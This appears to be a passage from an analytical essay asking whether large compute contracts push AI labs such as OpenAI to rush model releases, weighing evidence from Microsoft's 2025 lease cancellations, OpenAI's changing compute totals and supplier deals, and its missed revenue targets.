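Even the release dates leave room for argument about whether Google rushed Carbon. According to Mediafax's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon*, Google announced Carbon on October 28, only two weeks after it launched Argon. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a select group of cybersecurity defenders got Carbon first and subscribers had to wait until November.

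Outsiders also changed some launch dates. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government asked for time to assess it, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The government also had Fable 5 suspended within days of its release. In August 2026, OpenAI held back Astra for fear of what hackers might do with it, one of several such decisions that year (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). These interruptions lengthened the gaps between launches for reasons unrelated to compute commitments or leaders' beliefs.

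Such a small comparison could have revealed only a drastic change, such as OpenAI going from three flagships a year to one a month while the other labs kept their pace. It also can't separate the pressure of the 2025 deals from the effect of the extra compute they brought. A better test would compare how many days each lab spent safety-testing each model, but the labs don't publish that figure in a consistent form.

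### Owned chips and borrowed pressure

Google is an imperfect comparison despite its large cash reserves, because a company that owns its chips also has a fixed cost. It has already paid for the hardware, and leaving it idle saves little more than the electricity. In the formula for the extra cost of delay, Google is therefore in nearly the same position as a lab with a take-or-pay contract.

Google and OpenAI still differ in two ways. First, Google can move idle chips to its search engine, YouTube or cloud customers, so its recovery share is high. OpenAI has fewer other businesses to absorb spare capacity, so its recovery share depends more on strong demand for its models. The second difference is solvency. Google may lose market share if a Gemini model is late, but it won't miss a payment or cancel a funding round as a result.

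Google's conduct therefore shows that a lab can hurry without fear of default. It doesn't rule out pressure to keep machines in use, since Google also has machines that could sit idle.

Rivalry complicates the comparison further. If contracts push OpenAI to release early and Google speeds up to keep up, Google's haste would be a consequence of OpenAI's contracts, even though Google signed none of them. A researcher who used Google as the baseline would then subtract part of the effect being measured. If each lab matches half of any increase in the other's haste, the difference between them captures only half of the total effect on OpenAI. Rivalry of this kind could explain the equal 24-day changes in the table.

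Good evidence shows that labs do react to one another. In April 2025, the month of the Financial Times report, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*, OpenAI may now adjust its safeguards if another lab releases a high-risk system without similar protections. The company said it would do so cautiously and in public. The provision formally allows a rival's carelessness to affect OpenAI's own standards, and the pause pledges that the Index criticizes similarly depend on what competitors do.

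However, OpenAI's contracts could not have started all of the haste. OpenAI compressed the tests of GPT-4o in spring 2024, before there were any large contracts. A year later, the testers who spoke to the Financial Times described pressure on OpenAI from Google, Meta and others. Since 2025, OpenAI and its rivals may well have been pressuring each other. If so, easing one lab's contract obligations would slow that lab only as much as its rivals slowed too, and some of the benefit would occur at companies without such contracts.

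## Microsoft's cancelled data-center leases in 2025

In early 2025, as OpenAI began to sign its own large compute contracts, its biggest backer, Microsoft, was cutting back on data centers. Microsoft had leased more data-center space than any other company in 2023 and the first half of 2024, largely because it expected to host OpenAI's growing workloads. It then stopped signing leases and dropped some of its existing deals. If leaders' beliefs decide how much compute a company reserves, a change in Microsoft's forecast should explain the cutback. If obligations make companies hurry, Microsoft should have released AI products more slowly once it had reduced its obligations.

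### How much capacity, and at what stage

Analysts at the brokerage TD Cowen questioned landlords and suppliers, and wrote on February 21, 2025, that Microsoft had cancelled American leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts", according to *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025). The industry measures data centers by the electricity they draw, and the largest new AI buildings each use more than 200 megawatts.

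Most of the deals Microsoft dropped had not yet become leases. The table follows the analysts' list quoted in Gizmodo's *Analysts Notice Microsoft Quietly Cancelling Data Center Leases*. The last column gives the usual cost of withdrawing, because news reports don't include what Microsoft paid, if anything.

| Stage | What Microsoft dropped | Usual cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Several deals of more than 100 megawatts each | Staff time and legal fees |
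| Letter of intent | More than 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) on larger sites, which Microsoft let lapse | Nothing under the letter itself, but some goodwill |
| Statement of qualification, a preliminary agreement that normally leads to a lease | An unstated amount that Microsoft held back from turning into leases | Little or no rent, but more goodwill, because the landlord may have started building |
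| Contract for land | At least five parcels | Perhaps a deposit |
| Signed lease | About 200 megawatts, with at least two landlords | The remaining rent, unless the landlord is in breach or lets the tenant go |

A second note, on March 26, made bigger headlines. The analysts wrote that over six months Microsoft had abandoned more than 2 gigawatts of capacity in the US and Europe that was "in process to be leased" (quoted in Keegan, *Microsoft cancels 2 gigawatts’ worth of data centers, analysts say*). They wrote that it had also deferred or cancelled existing leases in both regions in the past month. The 2 gigawatts probably include much of what the February note listed, so the two totals shouldn't be added together.

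The research firm SemiAnalysis, which had told clients about Microsoft's exits in December 2024, thought the headlines were misleading. Patel, Ontiveros and Barkin (2025), in *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze*, wrote that the 2 gigawatts consisted of non-binding letters of intent, and that Microsoft still had about 5 gigawatts under binding leases due to start between 2025 and 2028. The 200 megawatts of cancelled leases equal about 4% of those 5 gigawatts. Patel and colleagues thought it was more important that Microsoft had frozen 1.5 gigawatts of its own construction, due to open in 2025 and 2026.

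Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025) report in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* that Microsoft dropped letters of intent around the world, including in Phoenix, Chicago, the UK, the Nordic countries, Australia, Japan, India and Latin America. They estimate that the whole pause removed over 3.5 gigawatts of capacity that Microsoft would otherwise have built by 2028.

Microsoft didn't contest the figures. It said it might "strategically pace or adjust our infrastructure in some areas" but would keep growing in every region, and that it still planned to spend over $80 billion on infrastructure in the fiscal year ending that June. In March it sent reporters the same statement word for word, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft cancels up to 2GW of data center projects, says TD Cowen*.

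### How Microsoft could leave

Landlords treated Microsoft's statements of qualification, which precede leases, as a signal to start building because nearly all of them had turned into leases, according to Capacity Media's *Microsoft cancels AI data centre leases amid oversupply concerns*. When Microsoft stopped converting them, those landlords had no lease under which to claim rent, and they may have borne some of the cost of its change of plan.

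Signed leases are harder to escape, but Microsoft seems to have cancelled some. TD Cowen suggested that it was using delays in power and construction as its justification, a tactic Meta had used in 2022, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft cancels 200MW of AI data center leases*. A lease for an unfinished building normally sets a date by which the space must be ready, and if the landlord misses it, the tenant may be able to leave. Much of the compute that AI labs have promised to buy also depends on unfinished buildings, so late delivery could weaken some of their obligations too.

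Microsoft could also leave its leases more easily because other tenants wanted the space. Babu and Lamba (2025), in *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*, report that Google took over capacity abroad and Meta did so in the US. *Microsoft abandoned data centre projects* (2025), a Bloomberg story in The Edge Malaysia, places Meta's share in Europe instead. The US is more likely, because it matches Bisnow's *Microsoft Canceling Data Center Leases, Walking Away From Deals, Analysts Say*, whose reporter had the analysts' note itself. Ontiveros, Patel and Xie add Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon to the companies that picked up sites. A landlord with a new tenant ready has little reason to fight the old one, so a company trying to leave the same leases in a slump would probably have paid more.

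### Oversupply, OpenAI or late buildings

TD Cowen's first explanation was that Microsoft had more capacity coming than it needed. A few weeks earlier, Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, had said on an earnings call that the company was short of power and space. Both could be true, because the surplus was relative to a forecast for later years, and some of it was in places that didn't suit ordinary cloud customers.

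The analysts also pointed to OpenAI from the start, and the following Monday they attributed the pullback to its move toward Oracle and other suppliers. By March they had combined the two explanations, writing that Microsoft had chosen not to support additional OpenAI training and that the cancellations suggested an oversupply relative to Microsoft's current forecast. The explanations are compatible, because Microsoft had a surplus after booking space for a customer it no longer expected to host.

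Delays are a weaker explanation. TipRanks' *TD Cowen says Microsoft cancellation of data center leases* reports that TD Cowen's analysts linked the cancelled leases to delays in power and supplies. Those delays help explain which leases Microsoft could leave, but not why it let letters of intent lapse or stopped building on its own sites. Patel and his co-authors found that those sites already had electricity and permits.

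Jordan Klein, an analyst at Mizuho, called the reported cancellations "business as usual" for a company that spends $80 billion a year, and said Microsoft had never signed many of the supposed leases. He was right that many were unsigned, but Microsoft had accounted for over 60% of new leasing and then stopped altogether, so its plans had changed.

### What Nadella expected

In November 2025, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, explained the pause to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. He said Microsoft didn't want to be "a hoster for one company". He said OpenAI was going to be a large independent business, and he expected any company of that size to eventually run its own data centers. He also didn't want to fill gigawatts of buildings with one generation of Nvidia chips, because each new generation needs different power and cooling,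 and Microsoft would still be writing off the old one for four or five years. Location also mattered, because European rules can prevent a data center in Texas from serving European customers.

These business reasons depend on a belief about AI. Patel asked whether a few labs might become the platform that every other company uses, which would make selling them raw compute the main business. Nadella replied that customers would want several models, along with databases and storage. He conceded that if a single model spread everywhere and kept learning from all its users, the contest would be over, but he didn't expect that. A leader who did expect it would have had good reason to build everything OpenAI asked for.

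Nadella's view of AGI is consistent with this. In February 2025, the month of the first TD Cowen note, he dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says there is an 'overbuild' of AI systems*. According to Patel's summary of that earlier interview in *Satya Nadella — Microsoft’s AGI plan & quantum breakthrough*, his preferred benchmark was 10% economic growth. In November he said he hoped AI might compress the 200 years of the Industrial Revolution into about 20.

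Altman reportedly expects AGI much sooner, but the evidence in these interviews is secondhand. Patel contrasted a leader expecting AGI in 2040 with Altman expecting it in three years. Nadella endorsed neither date and answered that a company should budget for research compute as it does for any research and let demand determine the rest. Altman's 2023 essay left the date open. Inferring his timeline from the size of OpenAI's contracts would be circular, because the question is whether beliefs explain the contracts.

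Nadella's November account may also make the decision look more deliberate than it was. Ontiveros, Patel and Xie think slow construction played a key role in Microsoft's loss of OpenAI's business. Microsoft's first data center for OpenAI in Wisconsin was still not running more than two years after work began, whereas Oracle opened its Texas site within about 16 months. OpenAI's departure may therefore have been as much its own choice as Microsoft's. Nadella's February remarks are better evidence, because he made them before he had a missed boom to explain. He predicted an "overbuild" of AI infrastructure and was "thrilled" to be leasing a lot of capacity in 2027 and 2028, when he expected prices to be lower. Microsoft's actions were consistent with that belief.

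Nadella also made a remark that gives some support to the contract explanation. Asked whether he believed the labs' forecasts of $100 billion in revenue, he said that an independent lab has to "put some numbers out there" to raise money and pay its compute bills. He knows the business because Microsoft is both an investor in OpenAI and its supplier. If he is right, compute bills influence what lab leaders predict in public, but he didn't suggest that the bills lead labs to cut safety tests.

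### The shortage and the return to leasing

By October 2025, Microsoft was telling investors that, instead of the expected surplus, it would have a shortage of cloud capacity until at least June 2026 (Foley, 2025, *Microsoft Q1 FY'26 earnings*). It planned to increase its AI capacity by more than 80% within the year and double its data-center footprint within two years (CRN Asia, *Microsoft Q1 earnings*). After giving up sites where it could have installed its own machines, it was also renting machines from "neoclouds", newer companies such as Nebius and Lambda that specialize in AI computing.

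Microsoft's capital expenditure kept rising, reaching $41 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported that the company expected to spend more than $50 billion in the next quarter. Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, estimate that by August Microsoft had signed binding contracts for over 10 gigawatts that year, worth about $300 billion. They attribute part of the shortage to Microsoft's October 2025 agreement to supply OpenAI with $250 billion of computing, which they say left too little for Copilot, its AI assistant, and Foundry, its service for renting out models.

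Microsoft's commitments fell and rose with its forecast, and the forecast behind the pause was wrong. This supports the idea that beliefs shape contracts. It isn't a natural experiment on whether contracts shape conduct, because Microsoft changed its forecast before it changed its commitments.

In November 2026 Microsoft was reported to be giving up capacity again, this time from Oracle. According to The Indian Express' *Microsoft is winding down Oracle deal to rent AI cloud capacity*, it had declined to renew a 2023 agreement to rent computing for its Bing search engine and had spent recent months switching the machines off. The machines used older Nvidia chips that no longer met Microsoft's needs. Because Microsoft let the contract expire, we can't use this case to judge what breaking one would cost.

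It also doesn't signal a general retreat by Microsoft, whose commitments to other cloud companies grew from $60 billion to $80 billion in a year, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft выходит из соглашения с Oracle по аренде вычислительных мощностей* (2026), even as it supervised neocloud projects more closely and left those it considered risky. Oracle says old chips are still in demand. In September it said customers were renewing contracts for four-year-old chips at 20% above the original price, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Microsoft* (2026). Oracle has an interest in saying this, but if it is true, prices rose when Nadella had predicted they would fall, and a lab stuck with aging machines in 2026 could have recouped much of their cost.

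### Whether Microsoft's AI products slowed down

There is little sign that the cancelled leases slowed Microsoft's AI products. Nadella told Patel that GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, had grown from 20 million to 26 million subscribers in one quarter of 2025. That autumn Microsoft was also releasing its own AI models, adding an agent to Excel and setting up a team to work on superintelligence. Ontiveros, Patel and Xie did find that Microsoft's software for running large AI clusters had stagnated between March and November, but they didn't blame the cancelled leases.

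This counts only slightly against the contract explanation, because Microsoft's obligations had hardly shrunk. It kept its 5 gigawatts of binding leases and its $80 billion budget, and most of the leased capacity it gave up would have come into use in 2027 or later. Many of its products also run on OpenAI's models, so their pace depends partly on OpenAI's. Subscriber numbers don't measure how long anyone spent on safety tests. A shortage of machines, rather than pressure from payments Microsoft owed, held back Copilot and Foundry.

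Microsoft's freedom to withdraw is also weak evidence that a lab could do the same. In this case Microsoft was mainly renting computing to others, and it could choose its customers. It made $194 billion in gross profit in the 2025 fiscal year, and its shares fell only 1.3% on the day of the March note. OpenAI and Anthropic need the compute for their own models, and if either announced that it had booked too much, it might have trouble raising money for its remaining contracts.

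## OpenAI's changing compute totals and its missed revenue targets

In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's compute commitments at about $1.4 trillion. In February 2026 the company told investors that it was aiming to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. The two numbers measure different things, and there is no sign that OpenAI owed its suppliers less after February than before. If what it owed had fallen that much, the contract explanation implies that OpenAI should have been under less pressure and slowed its releases.

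### What each total measures

| Total | Made public | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | November 2025 | Altman's figure for all commitments, firm and soft | About eight years |
| $600 billion | February 2026 | A spending target for investors | To 2030 |
| $856 billion | September 2026, from a July presentation | A forecast of spending on computing power and infrastructure | 2026 to 2030 |
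| $730 billion | November 2026 | An outside count of signed contracts, including maximum amounts | The life of each contract |
| About $750 billion | Second half of 2026 | "Computing commitments" in press reports | To the end of the decade |

Altman's total covered eight years, whereas the February figure covers about five, so both could belong to the same plan. If OpenAI had planned to spend $1.4 trillion from 2026 to 2033, with spending growing by 23% a year, it would have spent about $600 billion by the end of 2030. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft's alliance fractures as cloud exclusivity deal ends* describes the February figure as more than halving OpenAI's ambitions. OpenAI may well have cut its plans, but these totals don't show by how much.

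The $1.4 trillion also included both contracts and less binding promises. OpenAI's contracts with Oracle and Microsoft totaled $550 billion. Much of the rest probably came from OpenAI's autumn 2025 chip deals, which covered 26 gigawatts of equipment. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, 10 of those gigawatts were covered by a letter of intent with Nvidia and another 10 by a term sheet, a similar preliminary document, with the chip designer Broadcom. OpenAI was getting its Nvidia chips through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, so a total that includes both the chip deals and the cloud contracts may count some machines twice.

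The $856 billion comes from a presentation OpenAI prepared in July 2026 for a computing deal. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, points out that this is about 43% more than the February target, though the categories may differ because the later figure explicitly includes infrastructure. The figures also had different audiences, since in February OpenAI was addressing investors who worried about overspending, while a supplier negotiating a deal would want a big customer.

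OpenAI's forecast for its 2030 revenue rose along with the compute figure, from $280 billion in February to $350 billion by July. This fits the idea that expectations drive compute plans, but a company that wants to justify a larger compute budget also has a reason to raise its revenue forecast.

OpenAI does not owe either the $600 billion or the $856 billion. The closest figure to a total of its signed commitments is the $730.4 billion in compute contracts counted by the newsletter AIStockWire in *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which excludes data-center leases. The Wall Street Journal's figure of about $750 billion, in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), is similar but covers a different period. Oracle's five-year contract, for example, starts in 2027, so part of it falls after the end of the decade.

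### The deals behind the totals

| Supplier | What the deal covers | Legal form | Can OpenAI cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion of cloud computing over five years | Signed contract | Unknown |
| Microsoft | $250 billion of cloud computing | Signed contract | Unknown |
| Amazon | About $138 billion of cloud computing | Signed contracts | Unknown |
| CoreWeave and the chip maker Cerebras | $42.4 billion together | Signed contracts | Partly |
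| AMD | 6 gigawatts of chips | Definitive agreement | Unknown |
| Nvidia | At least 10 gigawatts of systems | Letter of intent | No purchase to cancel |
| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI designs | Term sheet | Probably no purchase to cancel |

The largest deal to fall through was Nvidia's. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced that Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. In December Nvidia's chief financial officer confirmed that the companies still had no definitive agreement. Early in 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was reconsidering the deal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded that the September agreement was "never a commitment", according to Asianet Newsable's *Is Nvidia's $100B Deal With OpenAI Stalled?*. Nvidia then moved toward taking a direct stake in OpenAI, reportedly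 worth $30 billion.

This change also affected OpenAI's incentives. Under the letter of intent, OpenAI would have received money as it installed machines, which would have rewarded fast building. The $30 billion stake did not depend on installation, so OpenAI lost that possible reward for speed. It also lost the prospect of up to $70 billion that could have paid its other bills. A supporter of the contract explanation could predict less haste because the reward was gone, or more haste because OpenAI could expect less money.

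AMD's agreement still rewards OpenAI for putting chips to use, by giving it the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares in stages as it does so. This gives OpenAI a reason to build data centers quickly and find work for the chips, but it could earn the shares without shortening a safety test. In November 2026 OpenAI also signed a six-year contract to rent 457 megawatts of AMD computing from the cloud company TensorWave, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*. The first capacity is due in the first half of 2027.

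AIStockWire found no cancellation terms for $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts, or 94% of the total it counted. Oracle's $300 billion and Microsoft's $250 billion make up most of that sum. The remaining $138 billion matches OpenAI's share of the Amazon contracts. AIStockWire counts $248 billion of those across OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to a minimum of $110 billion.

OpenAI has published no prospectus, so AIStockWire relied on suppliers' filings and company announcements, which don't give the terms of these contracts. OpenAI might owe every dollar, or it might be able to leave after paying a fee. Anthropic's terms are public only because it had to disclose them when it sold shares.

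Oracle's $300 billion contract with OpenAI averages $5 billion a month over five years. If OpenAI can cancel or postpone without a fee, the contract adds nothing to the cost of a two-month stop. If the contract is take-or-pay, and the stop idles 30% of the capacity and OpenAI recoups half the cost of that, the formula for the extra cost of delay gives $5 billion × 0.3 × 0.5 × 2 = $1.5 billion.

However, even if OpenAI's contract with Oracle were strict, the risk of paying for idle machines would have had little effect on its conduct in 2025 and 2026. ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* reports that the $300 billion agreement takes effect in 2027. Until then, the agreement could make OpenAI hurry only if its leaders were looking ahead, for instance because they wanted enough customers by the time the bills arrived.

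### Who pays if OpenAI can't

OpenAI first hoped to own some of its data centers. After the Stargate announcement in January 2025, its staff looked for sites across the US, and executives discussed a separate company that would build data centers and lease them back to OpenAI. The plan failed because borrowing on its own would have cost OpenAI much more than having a more creditworthy company, such as Oracle, sign the lease. OpenAI instead used data centers that others financed, and Tom's Hardware reports that it agreed to share any cost overruns or savings with Oracle.

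The planned Stargate site in Milam County, Texas, changed in a similar way. OpenAI wanted the site to be the first data center it built itself, but its partner SoftBank wanted to own it. They resolved this in January 2026, when each put $500 million into SB Energy, a developer that SoftBank controls. SB Energy builds and runs the campus, and OpenAI decides what goes inside it. At other sites in Texas and Wisconsin, banks discussed lending about $38 billion to the developer Vantage for buildings that Oracle would use to serve OpenAI. OpenAI would use the computing capacity without taking on the debt, according to finanzen.net's *NASDAQ-Titel Oracle-Aktie hofft auf Mega-Deal für Künstliche Intelligenz*.

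Oracle is the most exposed of OpenAI's large suppliers. OpenAI accounted for $300 billion of the $523 billion in future sales Oracle had under contract at the end of November 2025. By August 2026 the total had reached $664 billion, nearly ten times Oracle's annual revenue (Cape Fear Advisors, *Adding It Up*, 2026). In July the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's rating to one notch above junk because of the company's growing spending on AI (Asianet Newsable, *ORCL Stock Jumps Overnight*, 2026). When Oracle borrowed another $10 billion in November, it had to pay 7% to 8.5% interest.

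On November 20, Oracle announced that it had all the money it needed to fulfill its contract with OpenAI. Dina (2026) quotes the full statement in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, including the warning that any media reports to the contrary would be "incorrect and wrong". Oracle also said that its campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, was nearly complete, and that the next one, in Shackelford County, had all its permits. Oracle's shares rose as much as 3.3% after hours, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*.

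Oracle's statement answered doubts about its own ability to build, but it doesn't show that OpenAI can pay for what Oracle builds. Infobae's *Oracle asegura que tiene fondos para cumplir su contrato* (2026) notes that the deal still depends on OpenAI using the services it ordered. If anything, Oracle's risk has grown, because it has raised the money and is spending it on buildings for a customer that loses billions of dollars a year.

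*Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler sees little near-term contract risk for the big cloud companies. He sees more risk for smaller specialists that rely on expensive loans, if computing stops being scarce. Investors also seem to think suppliers carry much of the risk. On October 8, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, not the $70 billion that had circulated. Investors had reached the higher figure by adjusting OpenAI's number to match how Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day and Oracle's fell 6%, although Cape Fear Advisors caution that the timing doesn't prove the cause.

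The next big site may shift even more of the risk to suppliers. SB Energy, SoftBank's developer, plans a 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio. Nvidia discussed backing this campus with the $250 billion guarantee mentioned earlier, because OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating. SB Energy reports $439 billion of expected business but describes the figure in its filing as "a hypothetical estimate", and it expects to earn only about $1 billion of it within 24 months.

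Suppliers with this much at stake have a reason to be lenient. If OpenAI fell behind on its payments, Oracle would probably be better off accepting a slower schedule than being left with half-empty data centers and its own debts. OpenAI's obligations may therefore be more flexible in practice than the contracts suggest. But Oracle also needs OpenAI's revenue to grow, so it would have little reason to want OpenAI to delay a popular model.

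### The two renegotiations with Microsoft

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their partnership twice within six months. Microsoft (2025) announced the first new agreement on October 28, 2025. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until an independent panel confirmed that it had achieved AGI, but could spread the payments over a longer period.

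Microsoft and OpenAI changed the revenue share again in April 2026. OpenAI now pays the same percentage through 2030, regardless of its technical progress, "subject to a total cap" (Microsoft, 2026). Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, reportedly told investors that the cap is $38 billion, according to Exame (2026), which relies on The Information. Without the cap, the reported figures show that OpenAI's payments, at 20% of revenue, could have reached $135 billion by 2030, so the cap could save it up to $97 billion.

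The cap almost certainly dates from April 2026, though Exame dates it to October 2025. Microsoft's April announcement mentions the cap, and CRN's *Microsoft, OpenAI Alter Partnership Terms, Revenue Share* lists it among the April changes. Exame appears to have merged the April agreement with the October one, whose announcement doesn't mention a cap.

The cap on OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, which could save it up to $97 billion, is the clearest reduction in what OpenAI owes anyone. The change didn't obviously come from a new forecast about AI, since the two companies were quarreling over which products OpenAI could offer on Amazon's cloud. But it is a poor natural experiment for this question, because a revenue share works differently from a take-or-pay contract. If OpenAI delays a model and sells less, it also pays Microsoft less, which slightly offsets the lost revenue.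 Once OpenAI reaches the cap, it bears the full loss of any sale that a delay prevents. The cap therefore makes default less likely but eventually makes delay slightly more expensive.

If the cap counts payments from 2026 onward, OpenAI will reach it after $190 billion in revenue. It expected revenue of about $36 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, so on its own forecasts it would reach the cap in 2028.

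The April terms are also weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believe. Under the October terms, the revenue share would have ended early if the panel had confirmed AGI. OpenAI gave up that provision in return for the cap. On the same forecasts, the trade would lose money only if the panel confirmed AGI before OpenAI reached the cap in about 2028. Leaders who were sure this would happen should have been reluctant to accept. But they may have doubted that the panel would confirm AGI more than they doubted the technology, or cared more about the freedom to sell through other cloud companies, which they gained at the same time.

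### The report of April 2026

On April 27, the day Microsoft announced the cap, the Wall Street Journal published the most direct evidence so far that compute contracts worried people inside OpenAI. Its sources said Friar had told other leaders that OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if its revenue didn't grow fast enough. Reuters' summary, carried by The Standard, adds that OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets after losing ground to Anthropic among programmers and businesses. ChatGPT had also failed to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

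Altman and Friar called the report "ridiculous" in a joint statement and said they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can". That contradicts the suggestion of a rift, but it doesn't directly address whether Friar had voiced the fear or whether OpenAI had missed its targets. A chief financial officer can also support buying "as much compute as we can" while disagreeing about how much that is. The report relies on unnamed sources, so the fear remains plausible but unconfirmed.

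In 2025, the year before it missed its targets, OpenAI beat its own revenue goal by bringing in $13 billion, though it spent $34 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

If the Journal's sources were right, Friar's fear would support one step in the contract explanation, that large obligations lead to a fear of default. The report doesn't show the next step, that fear of default leads to haste. Edwards (2026) writes in *OpenAI CFO reportedly at odds with Sam Altman over missed revenue target* that Friar wanted more discipline over spending, which is a reason to sign fewer contracts. The accounts don't describe her asking for earlier launches or shorter tests.

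The reported disagreement between Friar and Altman also supports the belief explanation. They faced the same contracts and missed targets, but she reportedly wanted to hold back while he wanted to keep buying, so the contracts can't explain the difference. Different expectations about revenue could explain it, but so could their different jobs, since a chief financial officer is responsible for making sure the company can pay its bills.

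In December, the Journal reported that OpenAI had missed again, ending November with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook. The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify this. The Journal's sources largely blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, but OpenAI didn't release that model until November 17, so it can hardly account for the flat revenue in October and early November.

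OpenAI was not about to run out of money. It said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) puts its expected cash burn, the amount by which its spending exceeds its income, at $45 billion for 2026 and $40 billion for 2027. If OpenAI can spend all of the $130 billion, it can cover its cash burn well into 2028.

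The later years look harder to fund. In July OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. Subtracting the estimates for the first two years leaves $193 billion for the last three. If OpenAI burns about $15 billion in the last quarter of 2026, it would enter 2028 with about $75 billion and need to raise nearly $120 billion more to cover those three years. The estimate for 2027 assumes that revenue will triple to $105 billion. If revenue came in 20% lower and costs stayed the same, OpenAI would burn another $21 billion that year.

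Fear of default was therefore probably a weak motive in 2026, because a delay of a few weeks couldn't have made OpenAI miss a payment. The need to impress investors was probably stronger, because OpenAI would have to ask them for money long before its cash ran out.

### Commercial urgency and reduced safety

OpenAI took several steps to raise or save money before and after the April report, which show how urgently it needed revenue. A step supports the contract explanation only if it also involved haste as defined earlier, such as a shortened test or a weakened safety pledge.

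OpenAI began selling advertisements in ChatGPT in 2026. By December, they were bringing in $3 billion on an annualized basis, and the company planned to show them to more users. Advertising gives OpenAI a reason to keep people talking to ChatGPT for longer, which may be bad for some of them. But it also lets OpenAI earn more from existing users without a new model, so it could relieve some of the pressure to release one.

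In the spring OpenAI also announced that it would close Sora, its video generator, a commercial retreat it had planned before the Journal's report appeared. Closing a product leaves one fewer system to safeguard. It also frees chips for other work, which suggests that OpenAI's recovery share was high. OpenAI made another commercial retreat when expensive credit forced it to abandon its plan to own data centers. That decision had no visible effect on how the company tested its models.

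OpenAI's cuts were too inconsistent for its next payment to have been its only concern. Tom's Hardware reports that the company announced a rival to Microsoft's GitHub in March and bought a podcast for over $100 million in April.

Fundraising could give OpenAI a stronger reason to rush. Amazon promised $50 billion of the $110 billion that OpenAI raised in February 2026, but paid only $15 billion up front. OpenAI gets the other $35 billion if it meets certain milestones or goes public, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Wins Pentagon Work as Altman Tries to Square Circular Deals*. The companies haven't disclosed the milestones. If one of them is a model with certain abilities by a set date, a single safety delay could cost OpenAI billions of dollars, far more than a few weeks of idle machines would. If they concern revenue or Amazon's data centers, they would affect safety tests much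 less.

OpenAI has also postponed its stock-market listing. In spring 2026 it was aiming for the fourth quarter, but by December the Journal was describing a listing in 2027. OpenAI had also reduced the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it was seeking, which ended up at $1.25 trillion. A company preparing to sell shares has a motive to launch impressive products first, but also to avoid a safety scandal. The postponement itself doesn't show that OpenAI was rushing or cutting back on safety.

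OpenAI's cybersecurity plans deserve the closest attention. When Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reported on the December miss, OpenAI pointed to its advertising and cybersecurity businesses. It was preparing models for cybersecurity and similar markets, only months after it had held back Astra for fear of what hackers might do with it. Selling such models to vetted defenders could be responsible. But if OpenAI loosened its restrictions after a bad quarter, without new evidence that doing so was safe, that would be an example of a weakened safeguard, which the evidence so far does not include.

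In the same year, OpenAI also made decisions that cost it revenue. It paused some of its training for safety reasons, as a later section describes. By then, Friar's reported fear was already public and the contracts with Oracle and Microsoft were in force.

### Releases after the total fell

OpenAI's releases did not visibly slow after its stated compute total fell from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion. The four gaps between flagship models that began after February averaged 64 days, only about a week longer than the two gaps before them. Even that difference may be unrelated to money, because the US government's request to assess GPT-5.6 and OpenAI's caution over Astra both delayed releases.

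The release dates are weak evidence against the contract explanation. OpenAI had lowered a target, but there is no sign that Oracle, Microsoft or Amazon released it from a contract that month, so if signed obligations cause haste, the haste should have continued. It should also have continued if the leaders' beliefs cause it, since OpenAI still forecast that its 2030 revenue would be more than 20 times its 2025 revenue. The release dates therefore don't favor either explanation.

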